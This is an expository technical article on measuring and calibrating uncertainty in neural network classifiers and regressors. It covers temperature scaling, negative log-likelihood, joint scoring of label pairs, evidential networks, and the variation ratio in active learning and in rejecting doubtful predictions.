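With a temperature of 2, the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Minimising NLL on a separate set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, gives the temperature to use and takes a fraction of a second. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, choosing the temperature this way cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

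In the example with 100 forecasts, a temperature of 1.585 changes every 0.9 to 0.8, which removes all 0.044 of the calibration error. The other 0.500 of the loss remains because rescaling can't separate cases that the network gave the same forecast.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to a calibration test that Cox proposed in 1958. They prove that NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so it has no false minima, and that at the best temperature, the average NLL on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy is the NLL that a forecaster should expect if its probabilities are right, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the example, the network's forecasts of 0.9 have an entropy of 0.325, but their average NLL is 0.545. Once the temperature has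 turned the forecasts into 0.8, the entropy and the average NLL are both 0.500.

The method can fail when the calibration set is small. If the network makes no mistakes on it, NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fit makes the network completely certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 so that rescaling never makes a network more confident.

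They also ask why temperature scaling can correct errors left by training when both usually minimise the same loss. The traditional answer is that a network with a huge number of weights overfits its training data, while temperature scaling can hardly overfit because it fits a single parameter to fresh data. They caution that theoretical work on very large models has found a more complicated relationship between size and overconfidence.

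Some recalibration methods improve ECE without improving NLL. Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning cut the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.58%, slightly better than the 0.83% from temperature scaling. But *h-calibration* reports that, for the same design and dataset, histogram binning raised NLL from 0.358 to 0.502, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.209. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that its own method sometimes improved ECE but slightly worsened NLL on CIFAR-100.

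### Comparing models fairly

Comparing networks by raw NLL can be misleading because temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, can remove much of a network's calibration error. Suppose one network always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.9 and is right on 80 of 100 cases, and another always assigns 0.78 and is right on 78. Their NLLs are 0.545 and 0.527, so the second looks better. Temperature scaling lowers the first network's NLL to 0.500, below the second's, which stays at 0.527.

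Ashukha and colleagues found reversals like this in real comparisons. On ImageNet, test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over slightly altered copies of the same image, seemed to make deep ensembles worse by NLL. But when each method used its best temperature, the ensembles with augmentation scored better than those without it. The apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods, including dropout, over ordinary networks also shrank, and in most of the CIFAR comparisons the ordinary networks did as well.

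They conclude that NLLs should be compared only at each model's optimal temperature. To avoid needing extra data, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on each half and score the model on the other, then repeat five times with different splits. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) similarly uses temperature scaling to remove differences in overall confidence, which it describes as a confounder that can hide trends between models.

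Comparing rescaled scores is the right way to find out which model contains more information about the labels. Someone who has to use a network without rescaling it should still look at the raw NLL, because the miscalibration will affect its users. The rescaled score still had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy in the experiments, so it is far from a pure measure of uncertainty.

### Refine first, calibrate later

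People usually train a network for many epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest NLL on a validation set. Berta and colleagues argue that this is a mistake if temperature scaling follows. When they tracked an image classifier through training on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different epochs, and the version with the lowest total was best on neither.

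Their alternative is to apply temperature scaling after every epoch and keep the version whose NLL is lowest after rescaling. This works because refinement error equals the lowest NLL that any relabelling of the network's forecasts can achieve, and temperature scaling approximates the best relabelling with little computation. The version they keep may be more overconfident than the usual one, but the final rescaling corrects that.

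In tests with two image classifiers on three datasets, the method gave lower test NLL than stopping at the lowest raw NLL and then rescaling. The method was also tested on 196 datasets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets. It helped on most of those with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on small or easy datasets were noisy. The gain seems real, though a practitioner with little validation data has less reason to expect it.

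A single temperature also can't correct a network that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. Matrix scaling is more flexible because it multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. For 100 classes, this requires fitting 10,100 numbers. When Guo and colleagues fitted them to 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, the ECE of ResNet-110 rose to 25.49%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, report that careful regularisation, which penalises complicated corrections, controls this overfitting and gives substantial gains over existing methods of this type.

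### When the outcome is a number

In regression a network predicts a number, such as a distance or a blood pressure. A common approach is to have it output two values for each input, the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian. The NLL of an outcome $y$ is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors but increases the logarithmic term. For a given mean, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network learns to predict the typical size of its errors on similar inputs. Researchers commonly use this variance to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

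The formula uses a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so the NLL can be negative. For example, a perfect prediction with $\sigma$ = 0.01 scores −3.69. Changing the unit of measurement from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 to every score.

A less obvious problem with training on the Gaussian NLL is that poorly predicted points can have less influence than well-predicted ones. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. Training changes the mean in proportion to the gradient, $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. A point with an error of 0.01 and a matching $\sigma$ of 0.01 has a gradient of 100, while a point with an error of 0.4 and a $\sigma$ of 0.4 has a gradient of only 2.5. The second point's error is 40 times as large, but its gradient is one fortieth as large. With ordinary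 squared error, its gradient would be 40 times as large.

The effect reinforces itself. The network fits the easy region first and its predicted variance there shrinks, which gives that region even more weight. Elsewhere, it treats its errors as noise. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network with negative log-likelihood on a sine wave with very little noise, and after ten million updates it still fitted only part of the curve. With squared error, the network learned the curve in 100,000 updates.

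Some researchers see the weighting as an advantage because it lets a network ignore outliers. Seitzer and colleagues agree when the outcomes really are noisy. But in one of their datasets, which involves predicting how an object moves when pushed, the network neglected the points that were most important to predict correctly. A high predicted variance can therefore mean that the network failed to learn something it could have, and in such cases the variance is a poor estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

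Their fix, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best trade-off. The modified loss is only for training, and they advise using the ordinary NLL to evaluate the resulting model.

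*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on pulse signals of the kind that smartwatches record. The networks had to detect an irregular heart rhythm and estimate blood pressure. The best method depended on the task, the metric and whether the researchers looked at the whole test set or at smaller groups of cases. They used NLL for blood pressure, but for heart rhythm they relied on ECE and related measures, along with AUC, which measures how well the probabilities rank patients with the condition above those without it. A network that gives everyone the same probability would score poorly on AUC, but AUC can't detect overconfidence. Bench and colleagues stress reliability within small groups because a clinician may have only a few measurements from each patient, and a network with good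 average scores can still be unreliable for similar patients.

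## Can negative log-likelihood tell ignorance from noise?

Ordinary NLL can't distinguish ignorance from noise, because it uses only the members' averaged probabilities. On input C in the earlier example, three members give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05, which averages to 0.59. In another model, N, all five members give 0.59. Both models have an NLL of 0.528 if class 1 is correct and 0.892 if class 0 is correct. More test cases like this one wouldn't help, because each would add the same amount to both models' totals.

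The two models do differ in what they imply about a second label for the same input. If two doctors independently label the same scan, then under N the first label gives no information about the second, because the members agree on the odds. Under C, some members are badly wrong and the first label is good evidence about which ones, so it helps predict the second.

### Scoring two labels together

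To get the probability of a pair of labels, multiply each member's probabilities for the two labels, then average the products over the members:

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y_1 \mid x)\, p_m(y_2 \mid x)$$

For C, the probability that both labels are 1 is (3 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.05²) / 5, or 0.5425. The order of the steps matters. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards would give 0.59², or 0.3481, for both models. The joint NLL is minus the logarithm of the pair's probability:

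| Labels | Probability, C | Probability, N | Joint NLL, C | Joint NLL, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5425 | 0.3481 | 0.612 | 1.055 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.0475 | 0.2419 | 3.047 | 1.419 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.0475 | 0.2419 | 3.047 | 1.419 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.3625 | 0.1681 | 1.015 | 1.783 |

The joint NLL is also the NLL of the first label plus the NLL of the second label given the first. If the first label is 1, its NLL is 0.528 for both models. C's probability for another 1 then rises to 0.5425 / 0.59, or 0.92, because the first label is evidence for the three members that gave 0.95. N's probability stays at 0.59. A second label of 1 therefore adds only 0.084 to C's NLL but 0.528 to N's. If the second label is 0, C's NLL rises sharply.

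Which model scores better depends on why the average is 0.59. Suppose the network can't tell 100 scans apart. If the labels are deterministic, 59 scans always get label 1 and 41 always get label 0, so two labels of the same scan always agree. C then scores better, with an average joint NLL of 0.777 against 1.354 for N. If the labels are noisy, every scan has a 0.59 probability of getting label 1 each time, so two labels of the same scan often disagree. N then scores better, with an average of 1.354 against 1.858 for C. The average NLL for single labels is 0.677 for both models in both cases.

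Joint scoring therefore gives conflicting members a better score when there was something left to learn, and a worse one when they should have agreed on the odds. Confident and correct members still score better than conflicting ones. Five members that all gave 0.95 would score 0.103 on a pair of 1s, much better than C. Real cases often lie between the two extremes. If an input's true probability of class 1 is above about 0.88 or below about 0.20, C has the better expected score, and between those values N does.

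On input D, where the members' probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the probability of two 1s is 0.2544, compared with 0.2540 for independent labels with the same average. The joint score therefore barely distinguishes D from noise, even though the members' top classes split three to two, as they do on C.

With two classes, the probability of a pair of labels depends only on the average and variance of the members' probabilities, so two second-order distributions with the same average and variance get the same score. Telling them apart takes three or more labels.

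### Joint predictions over different inputs

Most datasets have only one label per input. Joint scoring can still work, because a member that is wrong about one input tends to be wrong about similar inputs, so a label for one input is evidence about the others. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark on this idea in *The Neural Testbed*.

They motivate it with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But someone who gets a dollar for each head in ten tosses should start with the unknown coin, keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin otherwise. That plan earns $7.25 on average, while tossing the fair coin every time earns $5. Nobody could work out this plan from predictions for single tosses, because those are the same for both coins.

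The benchmark generates random classification problems with two classes and two-dimensional inputs. A randomly initialised network with two hidden layers of 50 units sets the true probabilities. Each method trains on a sample of labelled points, and the researchers then score its predictions for single test inputs and for sets of ten different inputs taken jointly. They vary the noise level and the amount of training data. Since they know the true probabilities, they can report regret instead of raw NLL. These are the results for six of the methods:

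| Method | Regret, single inputs | Regret, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well on single inputs. On joint predictions, the three most popular ways of producing members (ensembles, dropout and variational inference) do about as well as one ordinary network. The fifth method adds a fixed, randomly initialised network to each member, which keeps the members different where there is little data to make them agree. Langevin sampling, which draws weights from the posterior by adding noise to the training steps, does best but needs orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

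Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. Performance correlated strongly with joint scores but not significantly with single-input scores. This is good evidence that joint predictions matter for decisions, at least in small artificial problems. I am more cautious about the poor result for ensembles, because the networks that generated the data had the same architecture as the networks under test. The researchers suggest this as one reason their single-input results differ from those on other datasets.

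*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, introduces a way to make joint predictions with less computation. The method attaches a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one. The epinet takes the ordinary network's internal features and a random vector, and its output shifts the logits. Each draw of the random vector gives a different set of probabilities and so acts as an ensemble member, but the large network runs only once. On ImageNet, a standard classifier with an epinet had a better joint NLL than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the classifier's single-input NLL.

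The paper also proves that a model can have a small expected NLL on single labels and still lead to choices no better than random guessing in some decision problem. A small expected joint NLL guarantees nearly optimal choices in any decision problem of the kind the paper covers, where the reward depends on an action and a set of labels.

Neither benchmark needs repeated labels for the same input, but the test inputs must be related enough that one label is informative about another. Points in two dimensions easily meet this condition, but two random photographs usually don't. Osband and colleagues note that with high-dimensional inputs, the sets might have to be very large before joint NLL measures anything that ordinary NLL doesn't, so they chose their test sets to avoid needing such large ones.

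### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs for training as well as scoring. It compares the network to a student who can peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing from peeking, so how much a student improves by peeking shows how much they didn't know.

In practice, they collect two independent labels for every training input and train one network to predict both by minimising the ordinary NLL of the pair. To measure its ignorance about an answer $y$, they compare the probability of $y$ before and after telling the network that the first label was $y$:

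$$V(y \mid x) = p(y_1 = y \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y, x) - p(y_1 = y \mid x)\,\big]$$

For input C this is 0.59 × (0.92 − 0.59), or 0.194, which equals the variance of the five members' probabilities. For N it is zero. But the method needs no members, because the network learns the pair probabilities directly from the data.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated on pairs, $V$ equals the average squared gap between its probability for $y$ and the true probability, taken over inputs that the network treats alike. They call this property second-order calibration. In the example of the 100 scans, a network that gives 0.59 for every scan is calibrated in the ordinary sense whether the labels are deterministic or noisy. To be second-order calibrated, it must also give a variance of 0.242 if the labels are deterministic and zero if they are noisy.

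The result gives error bars for the true probability, though they can be wide. When the network outputs a variance of $V$, the true probability lies within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the network's estimate at least 95% of the time. A variance of 0.0005 gives a margin of 0.1. C's variance of 0.194 gives a margin of almost 2, which excludes no value between 0 and 1.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. The goal was to predict the share of people who would choose each class, so that an image could be truly ambiguous. They also made a harder version by scrambling the middle of each image and adding extra classes. The table compares the squared error that each method estimated for its own probabilities with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes:

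| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction (better version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder images, but its estimate stayed the same because all its members had the same difficulty and continued to agree. Pair prediction got both figures nearly right. The comparison seems fair, because the other methods trained on the same two labels per image, as separate examples, and the ensemble was just as accurate. The epinet's low estimates show that a method with excellent joint scores in one setting can still understate its errors in another.

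Pair prediction can also apply to whole sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". A true statement can have a low probability because there are many other ways to answer, so they divided each statement's probability by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as the first answer. A ratio near 1 means that seeing the statement barely changed its probability. If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements can be at most one minus the average ratio, and in the experiment this mostly held. A calibrated model would never give a ratio above 1, but the ratio was about 10,000 on some malformed statements.

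The main difficulty is collecting more than one label for the same input. Two people can label the same photograph, but a patient's next five years can be observed only once. The labels must also be independent given the input. Copying one annotator's answer would violate this and make the data look deterministic. The guarantees cover only new inputs from the same source as the training data.

### Why one label per input is not enough

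A loss that works with ordinary single labels would be much more convenient. With NLL, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she really believes. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do the same for second-order distributions.

Suppose a forecaster holds belief C about an input. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the true probability of class 1 is 0.95 and a 40% chance that it is 0.05. She reports a second-order distribution $R$, which need not be her real belief. We then observe one label $y$ and score her report with a loss $L(R, y)$, which can be any function.

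Her expected loss is an average over the possible true probabilities and then over the labels. The label is 1 with a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.59, so her expected loss is

$$0.59\, L(R, 1) + 0.41\, L(R, 0)$$

Suppose another forecaster's belief is N, so she is certain that the true probability is 0.59. Her expected loss for the same report $R$ follows the same formula, so any report that is best for one forecaster is also best for the other. If C were the only best report for the first forecaster, it would also be the only best report for the second, who believes N. So no loss can make the truth the unique best report for both of them. The same reasoning applies to any two beliefs with the same average, and to any number of classes.

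A loss on single labels can at best make an honest report tie for the lowest expected loss. Ordinary NLL of the averaged prediction produces such a tie, because the first forecaster gets the lowest expected loss whether she reports C or N. Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem for classification, which rules out even ties under certain conditions. I think their theorem is too strong as written, because the Brier score of the averaged prediction seems to meet one set of their conditions and does allow ties. The argument above doesn't depend on their theorem.

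Using two labels avoids the problem because C and N imply different probabilities for pairs of labels. Bengs and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that learning about epistemic uncertainty seems to need a Bayesian prior. The prior then influences the amount of uncertainty estimated.

### Evidential networks

These results matter most for evidential deep learning, which trains a single network to output a second-order distribution directly. With two classes, the network outputs two positive numbers. Their ratio sets the average prediction, and their sum, the pseudo-count, works like a number of past observations. Outputs of 59 and 41 represent a prediction of about 0.59, as if from 100 observations. Outputs of 0.59 and 0.41 have the same average, but most of the distribution's weight lies near 0 and 1, as in C. The method needs only one pass through the network, so it takes far less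 compute than an ensemble.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) sorts the training losses into two types. One type, the inner loss, scores the average prediction. Outputs of 59 and 41 then receive exactly the same loss as 0.59 and 0.41, so the labels don't determine the pseudo-count, which depends instead on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights.

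An outer loss scores every probability in the second-order distribution and averages the scores. If the label is 1, the loss is 1.229 for C and 0.528 for N. The earlier inequality between the two ways of averaging means that a single point never has a higher loss than a spread with the same average, so training pushes the network towards complete certainty about the probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that this happens regardless of the sample size. For example, after ten tosses of a coin, the loss is lowest for someone who claims to know its bias exactly.

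Most evidential methods therefore add a penalty for certainty, which grows as the reported distribution moves away from a uniform one. The designer chooses the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. For coin tosses with NLL as the underlying loss and the penalty applied to every toss, the best report is the Bayesian posterior of someone who started from a uniform prior and saw $1/\lambda$ tosses with the observed share of heads. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the report always looks like the result of ten tosses, even if there were ten million.

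Bengs and colleagues require uncertainty to shrink as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They prove that too small a $\lambda$ violates the first requirement and too large a $\lambda$ violates the second. In simulated tosses of a fair coin, they also measured the entropy of the best report in bits, on a scale from 0 to 9.97. After ten tosses, it was 0 with a $\lambda$ of 0.00001, 7.38 with 0.1 and 9.96 with 10. The data were equally informative in each case, so the designer's choice of $\lambda$ accounts for nearly the whole range. Entropy kept falling as they added tosses, which is consistent with a penalty counted once for the whole dataset. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the amount of uncertainty is arbitrary than that it fails to vanish.

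In a simulation, Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with a reference distribution. To get the reference, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples of data and recorded how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data, and changing $\lambda$ didn't remove the difference. When they trained 40 networks with an unpenalised inner loss on the same 1,000 points, the pseudo-counts varied widely from run to run. With an unpenalised outer loss, the pseudo-counts were still growing after 15,000 epochs.

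Their reference is disputable, and they don't claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the predictions would vary with new data, so it would be narrow for a network that makes the same mistake every time. But evidential networks also did badly when Johnson and colleagues compared the networks' error estimates with the actual errors. On the relabelled photographs, the estimated squared error was 0.053 and the actual one was 0.430.

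Evidential networks have strong results in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues accept these results and explain that the task only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher scores than familiar ones, so the size of the scores doesn't matter. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which work despite poor estimates of uncertainty. They suggest bringing back uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the results but loses some of the savings in computation.

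*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) instead takes a second-order distribution as given and uses a proper scoring rule to derive measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from it. The impossibility argument doesn't apply here because the scoring rule doesn't have to produce the second-order distribution. The measures still depend on how well that distribution represents the model's epistemic uncertainty.

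## What does the variation ratio measure?

The variation ratio counts how often a model's members disagree about the class. Unlike NLL, it needs no correct labels, so a system can calculate it for a new input before anyone knows the answer. Each member votes for its top class. If $f$ of the $M$ members vote for the most common choice, then

$$\text{variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{f}{M}$$

The variation ratio measures the spread of data that come in categories, where a standard deviation makes no sense. If 70 of 100 people name apples as their favourite fruit and the other 30 name something else, the variation ratio is 0.3. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) cites Linton Freeman's 1965 textbook *Elementary Applied Statistics* for the measure.

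### Votes and probabilities

The formula above is the vote form. Gal and colleagues write down a different one, the probability form, which averages the members' probabilities and subtracts the largest average from one:

$$1 - \max_c \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c \mid x)$$

The two forms can give very different results, as the five-member example shows:

| Input | Votes for class 1 and class 0 | Vote form | Probability form |
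|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 5 and 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B (noisy, agreed) | 5 and 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C (conflict) | 3 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| D (near the boundary) | 3 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.496 |

The vote form is zero for B because all five members prefer class 1, even though they give it a probability of only 0.55. It therefore doesn't reflect the noise. It is 0.4 for both C and D, although D's two dissenting members barely prefer class 0. Raising their probabilities for class 1 from 0.48 to 0.51 would cut D's vote form to zero.

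With $K$ classes, the vote form ranges from 0 to $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. It changes in steps of $1/M$, so a small ensemble can't always reach the top of the range. Five members voting on two classes can only produce 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so C and D already have the highest possible value.

The probability form changes smoothly and reflects the noise in B. But like NLL, it uses only the averaged probabilities, so it measures total uncertainty and barely distinguishes B's noise from C's conflict. It also works with a single network, where the vote form is always zero because there is only one vote.

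A third version draws a label at random from each member's probabilities instead of taking the top class. On B, each draw gives class 1 with a probability of 0.55, so the labels split even though the members agree perfectly. As the number of draws grows, the result approaches the probability form, 0.45. With few draws it is too low on average, because whichever class happens to be ahead counts as the most common one. On B it averages about 0.31 with five draws and 0.44 with a hundred. Unlike taking top classes, drawing labels therefore mixes noise in the outcome with disagreement between members. Anyone comparing published variation ratios needs to know which version each one uses.

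### The error of the best guess

If the averaged probabilities are right, the probability form is the expected error of the best single guess. Error here means the *zero-one loss*, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over many cases is the error rate. Guessing class $c$ is wrong with probability one minus the average for $c$, so the best guess is the class with the largest average. On input C the best guess is class 1, which would be wrong 41% of the time.

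Zero-one loss is a proper score but not strictly proper. If the true chance of rain is 70%, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 both lead to the guess "rain" and the same expected error of 0.3. The only part of a forecast that affects this loss is which class it ranks first, and any measure built on the loss has the same limitation.

The expected error can be split into two parts. Each member has its own best guess, with an expected error of one minus its largest probability. Averaging these errors over the members gives an estimate of the aleatoric part, and what remains is an estimate of the epistemic part:

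| Input | Expected error of the ensemble's guess | Members' own expected error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B (noisy, agreed) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C (conflict) | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| D (near the boundary) | 0.496 | 0.48 | 0.016 |

On C, someone who learned which member was right could follow it and cut their error rate from 41% to 5%. On D, learning this would hardly help. The difference therefore separates C from D, which the vote form can't do, and C from B, which the probability form does badly.

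To see how the difference relates to voting, let $c^*$ be the class with the largest average probability. Then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ \max_c p_m(c \mid x) - p_m(c^* \mid x) \right]$$

A member whose most probable class is $c^*$ adds nothing to the sum. Any other member adds the gap between its highest class probability and its probability for $c^*$. On C, two of the five members have a gap of 0.90, which gives 0.36. On D, two have a gap of 0.04, which gives 0.016. The vote form counts each of these members as a full vote against $c^*$, regardless of the size of the gap. The difference can't be negative because no gap can be.

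The drawback is that the difference is zero whenever all members share a top class, however far apart their probabilities are. Suppose five members give class 1 probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The ensemble's guess has an expected error of 0.25, and so do the members' own guesses on average. Finding out which member was right wouldn't change the guess, so by this measure there is nothing to learn. The measure is fine for someone who only has to name a class, but a surgeon who operates only when the probability of a tumour is above 0.9 would want to know whether it is 0.55 or 0.95. Replacing zero-one loss with NLL makes the measure sensitive to such differences, and the same subtraction then gives mutual information.

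### Choosing which images to label

Much of the evidence for the variation ratio comes from active learning. Gal and colleagues started with 20 labelled images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a small network with dropout. In each of 100 rounds they scored the unlabelled images, added labels for the ten with the highest scores and retrained the network. They compared several scores and averaged three runs of each:

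| Score | Labelled images to reach 10% error | Labelled images to reach 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the mean standard deviation is the spread of the members' probabilities for each class, averaged over the classes. The variation ratio needed the fewest labels, but its lead over mutual information and entropy is small for an experiment with three runs. In a separate comparison with 1,000 labelled images and a larger validation set, the error was 1.64% with the variation ratio, 1.74% with entropy, 1.80% with mutual information and 4.66% with random choice. The evidence is solid that selecting images by any of the three measures works far better than selecting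 them at random.

The variation ratio failed on a medical task. Gal and colleagues had 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant, and the variation ratio gave every unlabelled image the same score. They explain that the network gave most malignant images only a slightly higher probability of cancer than it gave the benign ones.

This explanation fits the vote form better than the probability form in the paper. Suppose every dropout pass gives one image a 0.20 probability of cancer and another image 0.25. All the votes are then for "benign", so the vote form is zero for both images. The probability form is 0.20 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so it can still rank them. Islam, one of the paper's three authors, also describes the measure in his dissertation as a count of predicted labels. The good results on digits therefore probably came from the vote form, although the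 paper's formula is the probability form.

Beluch, Genewein and colleagues used the vote form explicitly in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*. They compared an ensemble of five networks against 25 dropout passes and against a single network scored by entropy. The table shows how many labelled CIFAR-10 images each method needed to reach 85% accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is calculated from their figures.

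| Method | Images needed | Images needed with random choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% |
| Single network, entropy | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% |

The ensemble needed far fewer images than dropout or the single network, but this was also true when the images were chosen at random, because ensembles are more accurate to begin with. Compared with random choice, the three methods saved nearly the same proportion of labels. The savings differed more at 80% accuracy, where the ensemble saved 22%, dropout 16% and the single network 12%.

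Beluch and colleagues tested this more directly by swapping the chosen images. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, they trained a dropout network on the images the ensemble had picked, and an ensemble on the images dropout had picked. The dropout network did almost as well as the ensemble had on the same images, while the ensemble did only slightly better than dropout had. The researchers conclude that the ensemble's votes pick better images. This is stronger evidence than the label counts because it holds the images fixed and changes only the network trained on them.

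They also found that the vote form worked on an unbalanced medical dataset, where they trained ensembles to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease present in about a fifth of the images. After 21,000 labelled images, the ensemble reached an AUC of 0.983 with the variation ratio and 0.965 with random choice. In the early rounds, the variation ratio selected images of diseased eyes much more often than random choice would. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy after 240,000 images was 45.8% with the variation ratio and 43.9% with random choice.

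### Rejecting doubtful predictions

A system can also use the variation ratio to decide when to refuse a prediction and hand the case to a person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared measures for this purpose on ordinary and corrupted test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of European traffic signs. They set each measure's threshold on validation data, aiming to reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted.

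Rejecting doubtful cases improved accuracy with every measure. On corrupted digits, a single network was right 76% of the time. When it rejected about half the images, it was right on 96% of the rest.

The vote form with an ensemble had the best average rank among 15 combinations of measure and method, at 2.83. The next best was 6.08. The probability form, which Weiss and Tonella call mean softmax, had an average rank of 6.31 with the same ensembles. With dropout, the vote form's average rank of 7.33 was slightly worse than the probability form's 6.92.

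The lead looks less impressive next to the acceptance rates. These are the results for ensembles on ordinary test images with the 10% target:

| Dataset | Form | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Share accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Vote | 98% | 95% | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Probability | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | Vote | 97% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Traffic signs | Probability | 99% | 68% | 0.81 |
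| CIFAR-10 | Vote | 94% | 83% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probability | 94% | 83% | 0.88 |

On MNIST and the traffic signs, the vote form accepted more inputs and made more mistakes on them. That trade raises the combined score, but a designer who asked for stricter rejection might not want it. The vote form probably accepted more because its values change in coarse steps. If all the networks agree on more than 90% of the correctly classified digits, no threshold on the votes can reject 10% of them without rejecting everything. On CIFAR-10, both forms accepted the same share of inputs and had the same score.

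Weiss and Tonella warn that the steps make it hard to hit a target rate. They found that about 20 members were enough for the other measures, but that the vote form might need substantially more. They recommend the vote form for people who can run many members and suggest mutual information, entropy or the probability form for everyone else.

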